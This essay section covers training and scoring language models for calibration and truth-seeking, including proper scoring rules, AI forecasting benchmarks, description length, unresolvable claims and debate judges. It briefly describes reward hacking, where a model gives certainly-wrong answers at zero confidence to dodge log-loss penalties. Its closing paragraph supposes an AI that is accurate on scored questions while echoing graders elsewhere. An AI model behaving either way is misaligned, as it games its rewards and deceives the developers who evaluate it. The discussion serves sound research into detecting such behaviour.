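Ordinary training often discourages calibrated answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that models guess when unsure because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way.

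Kalai and colleagues would tell the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90% a mistake costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. On the minimum wage this would discourage bluffing, but the examiners would still need an answer key.

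Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence q. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of q. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports q = p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p^2, so the most likely answer is always the best one. The model therefore has no reason to avoid the Brier penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero. With log loss, it would have a reason to do this, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average (using natural logarithms), while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn zero.

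That experiment took its correct answers from existing datasets, whereas *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) took them from later events. The researchers collected news articles published up to a certain date, generated questions about what would happen next, and trained a model with log loss on 5,120 of them. A separate language model with access to later news decided what had happened. The same group, with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock among the co-authors, later compared five proper scores as training rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026).

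The calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, with the forecasts sorted into ten bins. The baseline for the question-answering model is training that rewarded correctness alone, while the baseline for each of the others is the same model before training.

| Reward and test | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier, questions like those in training | 0.37 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
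| Correctness and Brier, six other kinds of question | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Log loss, 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Log loss, 965 questions from the news | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |
| Brier, the same 965 questions | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

Before training, the model tested on Metaculus questions did barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. After training, it beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. On the 965 news questions, 28.5% of the events happened, so always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The trained models scored 0.165, so their forecasts reflected some information about individual events as well as the average rate.

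Brier and log loss produced almost equally accurate forecasters. A third proper score, which puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50%, in theory rewards the same honest report, but training with it left the calibration error at 0.095. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### How good AI forecasters are now

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Metaculus matches a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals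 led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

ForecastBench's organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and have extrapolated since, which they acknowledge is a weakness in the comparison. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' past performance. The Metaculus contest doesn't have this problem, since its professionals forecast the same new questions as the bots.

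Market prices are harder to beat. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup and that none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants receive the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 entrants had done worse than that price, and that none had beaten it after correcting for the number of entrants tested. An AI can do well on such questions by staying close to the price, but there is no market price for whether past minimum-wage increases reduced employment.

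### Log loss is a code length

A developer who scores forecasts by log loss is also using a form of minimum description length (MDL). The statistician Philip Dawid called this way of judging models "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster sees the outcomes x1, x2 and so on in order, and gives each a probability based on the earlier ones. By the chain rule of probability, the forecasts multiply to the probability of the whole sequence:

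P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × ... × P(xn | x1, ..., xn−1)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log2 P(x1, ..., xn) = total log loss

The left-hand side is the length of the code that this forecaster's probabilities define for the data, so the forecasts with the lowest total log loss also compress the outcomes best.

The ten neighbouring counties illustrate the identity. Suppose a forecaster starts with no opinion and gives each new county a probability of falling behind equal to

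(counties that have fallen behind so far + 1) / (counties seen so far + 2)

The first forecast is 1/2. If the first county falls behind, the next forecast is 2/3. Over all ten counties, seven of which fell behind, the probabilities given to the actual outcomes multiply to 1/1,320, regardless of the order of the counties. The total log loss is 10.37 bits, exactly the code length the Bayesian mixture gave for the same data.

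MDL's penalty for complexity appears here as the extra error a forecaster makes while learning. A forecaster who has to estimate a parameter from t observations predicts slightly worse than one who knows it, with a log loss about 1/(2t) higher on average, in natural logarithms. Over 500 observations, this adds up to roughly ½ log2(500), or 4.48 bits, the same as the two-part code's penalty for the minimum-wage effect. About half of it comes from the first 22 observations. A needlessly flexible model needs no separate penalty, because its early mistakes already worsen its total score.

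The two standards therefore agree while outcomes keep arriving, provided the developer uses log loss. Scoring forecasts also avoids part of the problem with description languages, because a forecast of 70% gets the same score whatever language the forecaster's program is written in.

Simplicity criteria and outcome scoring can differ when theories disagree only about cases no one has observed. If no state has set its minimum wage above 70% of typical local pay, the theory that minimum wages never reduce employment has the same log loss as the theory that they do so only above that level. A simplicity criterion could still choose between them, but outcome scoring would leave them tied until some state tried a higher minimum. Until then, there will be no outcomes to train the AI's probability that a minimum of 80% would reduce employment.

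### Claims that no event will settle

Contested factual claims differ greatly in when, or whether, events can settle them. A forecast of next year's murder rate can be checked once the figure is published, but nobody can check in the same way whether a change in policing caused the rate to fall, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the change. A prediction market couldn't pay anyone for correctly explaining why one ethnic group earns more than another, because no event will reveal the answer. Some historical disputes, such as the origin of covid-19, could in principle end with a discovery but may never do so.

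The datasets used for training leave such claims out. In both of their studies, Turtel and colleagues discarded questions whose outcomes they could not clearly establish. This makes sense for training a forecaster, but it removes the questions on which a developer most needs a truth target.

If graders labelled the unresolved claims instead, the AI would become calibrated to their labels, and it could look overconfident when scored against a different panel's labels.

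### Forecasting future studies

One remedy is to score the AI's forecasts of research that isn't finished yet. Developers could ask it what a new minimum-wage study will find, or whether an old result will replicate, and score its answers once the results are in. The AI could not have memorised the results, and researchers would produce them without having the AI in mind.

This works well for randomised experiments. If a lottery decides which applicants get a place in a job-training scheme, the difference between winners' and losers' later earnings measures the effect of the offer, apart from chance. An AI with a good record on many such lotteries has shown that it can predict causal effects, at least for policies that governments are willing to assign at random.

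With other designs, the AI learns to predict the study's flaws as well. Suppose one camp believes a higher minimum wage lowers teenage employment by one point. Another believes it has no effect, but that states tend to raise their minimum wage just before a downturn, so the usual method will show a fall of one point anyway. Both camps will forecast the same result for the next study, so neither that study nor a replication with the same method can show which camp is right.

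Selective publication distorts the target too. Suppose the true effect is a fall of half a point, every study has a standard error of half a point, and journals publish only estimates at least two standard errors from zero. The published estimates will average a fall of about 1.2 points. An AI that perfectly predicted the published literature would estimate an effect more than twice the true size. Developers could reduce this error by using only studies whose authors had committed to publishing whatever they found.

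### Proxies and conditional forecasts

A developer can also replace an unresolvable claim with resolvable questions that bear on it. These questions are most useful when the camps make different forecasts. If one camp gives each event a 60% chance, the other gives it 40%, and the first camp is right, each independent question adds about 0.12 bits to the first camp's lead on average. About 57 questions would bring the odds to 100 to 1. If both camps give 60%, no number of questions will distinguish them.

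Policy debates seem to call for conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that these forecasts can mislead because the condition may come true for reasons that also affect the outcome. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a downturn before the election, and that the opposition wins 80% of the time after a downturn and 40% otherwise. Suppose also that the winner has no effect on the economy, which has a 70% chance of being weak next year after a downturn and a 20% chance otherwise. The correct conditional forecasts of a weak economy are then 43% if the opposition wins and 26% if it loses. A proper scoring rule would reward the AI for giving these forecasts, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude from them that the opposition harms the economy.

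Forecasting each case separately, with and without a downturn, removes the difference. Alexander suggests that an AI could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but manageable for a machine. The method still depends on having thought of the right variables, just as the gun-law studies depended on the choice of controls. Only one of the combinations will occur, so hardly any of the forecasts will ever be scored.

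Skill at ordinary forecasting also doesn't guarantee skill at conditional forecasting. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened otherwise. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also tests forecasts in simulated worlds. Such tests can show whether an AI confuses causes with correlations, but not whether it understands the American labour market, because programmers wrote the simulation's rules.

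### Panels and debates

Training could reward an AI for predicting what a panel of experts will conclude after studying a question. That makes any question resolvable, but it also brings back the risk of capture.

Choosing panellists by their forecasting record would limit favouritism if one camp had a better record than the other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to discuss long-run dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The experts were more worried about catastrophe than the superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. Their records therefore gave little reason to trust one group over the other on the long-run dangers.

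In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme in AI safety, offers a small piece of evidence. Among about a dozen designs for an automated judge of answers to hard conceptual questions, a debate-based one stood out, with a correlation of 0.595 between its scores and human ratings. The study warns that this agreement may not hold once a model trains against the judge. The correlation also measures agreement with people, so a judge that shared the raters' political mistakes would score higher.

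### Who chooses the questions?

Even when every question is resolvable and none is biased, the choice of questions can decide which AI looks more truthful. Suppose one AI has a Brier score of 0.10 on crime and 0.25 on the economy, and another has the reverse. If 70% of the questions are about crime and the rest are about the economy, the first AI has the better overall score, 0.145 to 0.205. If 70% are about the economy and the rest are about crime, the second AI leads by the same margin.

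Language models can now choose the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions at scale. Automation makes it harder to slip in a few favourable questions by hand, but the questions will reflect whatever the news covers and whatever topics the model tends to select. Short-term questions also dominate because they resolve first. Good Judgment makes this criticism of ForecastBench in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, noting that its resolved questions lean towards short horizons and figures from regular data series.

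The source used to settle a question also affects what a model learns. An AI asked whether Turkmenistan would *report* any covid-19 cases would have scored best by saying no, whatever it believed about infections. If a government manipulates its unemployment figures, a model trained to predict them will learn to predict the manipulation. Developers can reduce this problem by wording each question as a forecast of what a named source will publish, and by not presenting the answer as a fact about actual unemployment.

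Good overall calibration can hide a political slant. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 70% to many claims, half of which please one camp and half the other. If 60% of the claims that please the first camp come true, and 80% of those that please the second, the total is 70% and the AI looks perfectly calibrated. The ten-point slant raises its Brier score by only 0.01. A developer who checked the first camp's claims separately would need about 170 resolved claims for an 80% chance of detecting the error. Collecting that many is feasible for elections or economic statistics, though someone has to decide which camp each claim pleases.

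### Does the skill carry over?

A developer who trains an AI to be calibrated on resolvable questions can trust it on other questions only if the skill carries over. Damani and colleagues found mixed results. Calibration error fell to 0.03 on questions like those in training, but was still 0.21 on other kinds of question, though that was well below the original model's 0.40. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed. But all of these questions, which included trivia and school mathematics, had known answers. Disputed questions, such as what causes crime, surely differ more from the training questions than these did.

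Human forecasters' calibration also varies by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the frequency of events but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* bears more directly on disputes. It distinguishes truth-seeking from honesty with an imaginary chatbot of 1543, trained on church texts and asked about Copernicus. The chatbot could honestly report its belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. A truth-seeking one would question that belief and ask which theory better predicts the observations. The study lists seven ways to fall short of this:

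- hiding conceptual confusion
- trying too hard to be acceptable
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- going along with the user's opinion while reasoning
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to test

The fellows found workable measures for six of the seven, then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, the training failed to improve the other measure or made it worse. Training with the Brier score made models better at forecasting, by improving both calibration and refinement, and somewhat less inclined to tailor answers to what people find acceptable. But none of the training outside forecasting made models more accurate forecasters. When the fellows varied the models' instructions, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at judging academic papers.

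Some of the helpful methods also interfered with each other. One rewarded models for mentioning more of the considerations people had raised about a question, and it improved their reasoning on other subjects and measures. The fellows expected it to combine well with the Brier reward, since one method teaches a model to think of considerations and the other to weigh them. But models trained with one method and then the other did poorly. The fellows call the study preliminary, and better training might remove the conflict. For now, a developer can't assume that a model with a good Brier score will also think of the strongest argument for an unpopular view.

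The fellows also tried to score open-ended answers by how much they helped another model predict outside information, such as web search results. This measure was the closest to this section's problem, and if it had worked, it would have extended outcome scoring to claims that never resolve. It was the only measure that failed. Different predictor models disagreed about which answers helped, and the scores did not correlate with an established ranking of the models.

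Two of the other measures don't need outcomes. One relies on Bayes's rule, which implies that someone who reasons correctly can't predict which way their opinion will move. If a model that starts out 60% confident in a claim about the minimum wage usually ends higher after thinking, and one that starts at 40% usually ends lower, their reasoning is reinforcing what they already believed. The fellows report that models with more of this bias also did worse at forecasting and at judging papers. A developer could apply the test to any dispute, even one that can't be resolved. The test detects biased reasoning but doesn't show which answer is right, and a model that never changed its mind would pass. The other measure, consistency between a model's beliefs, has the weakness seen in Krestnikov's experiments, where a consistent false rule did about as well as the truth.

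An AI can usually tell which questions will be scored, because they come with a resolution date and a source that will settle them. So it could learn to forecast accurately on those and repeat its graders' opinions on the rest, and its record would look the same as that of an AI that was honest throughout. To tell the two apart, developers could test the model on disputes that had looked unresolvable until a randomised trial settled them. They would train it only on material from before the trial, ask it the causal question as people argued about it then, and compare its probability with the result.
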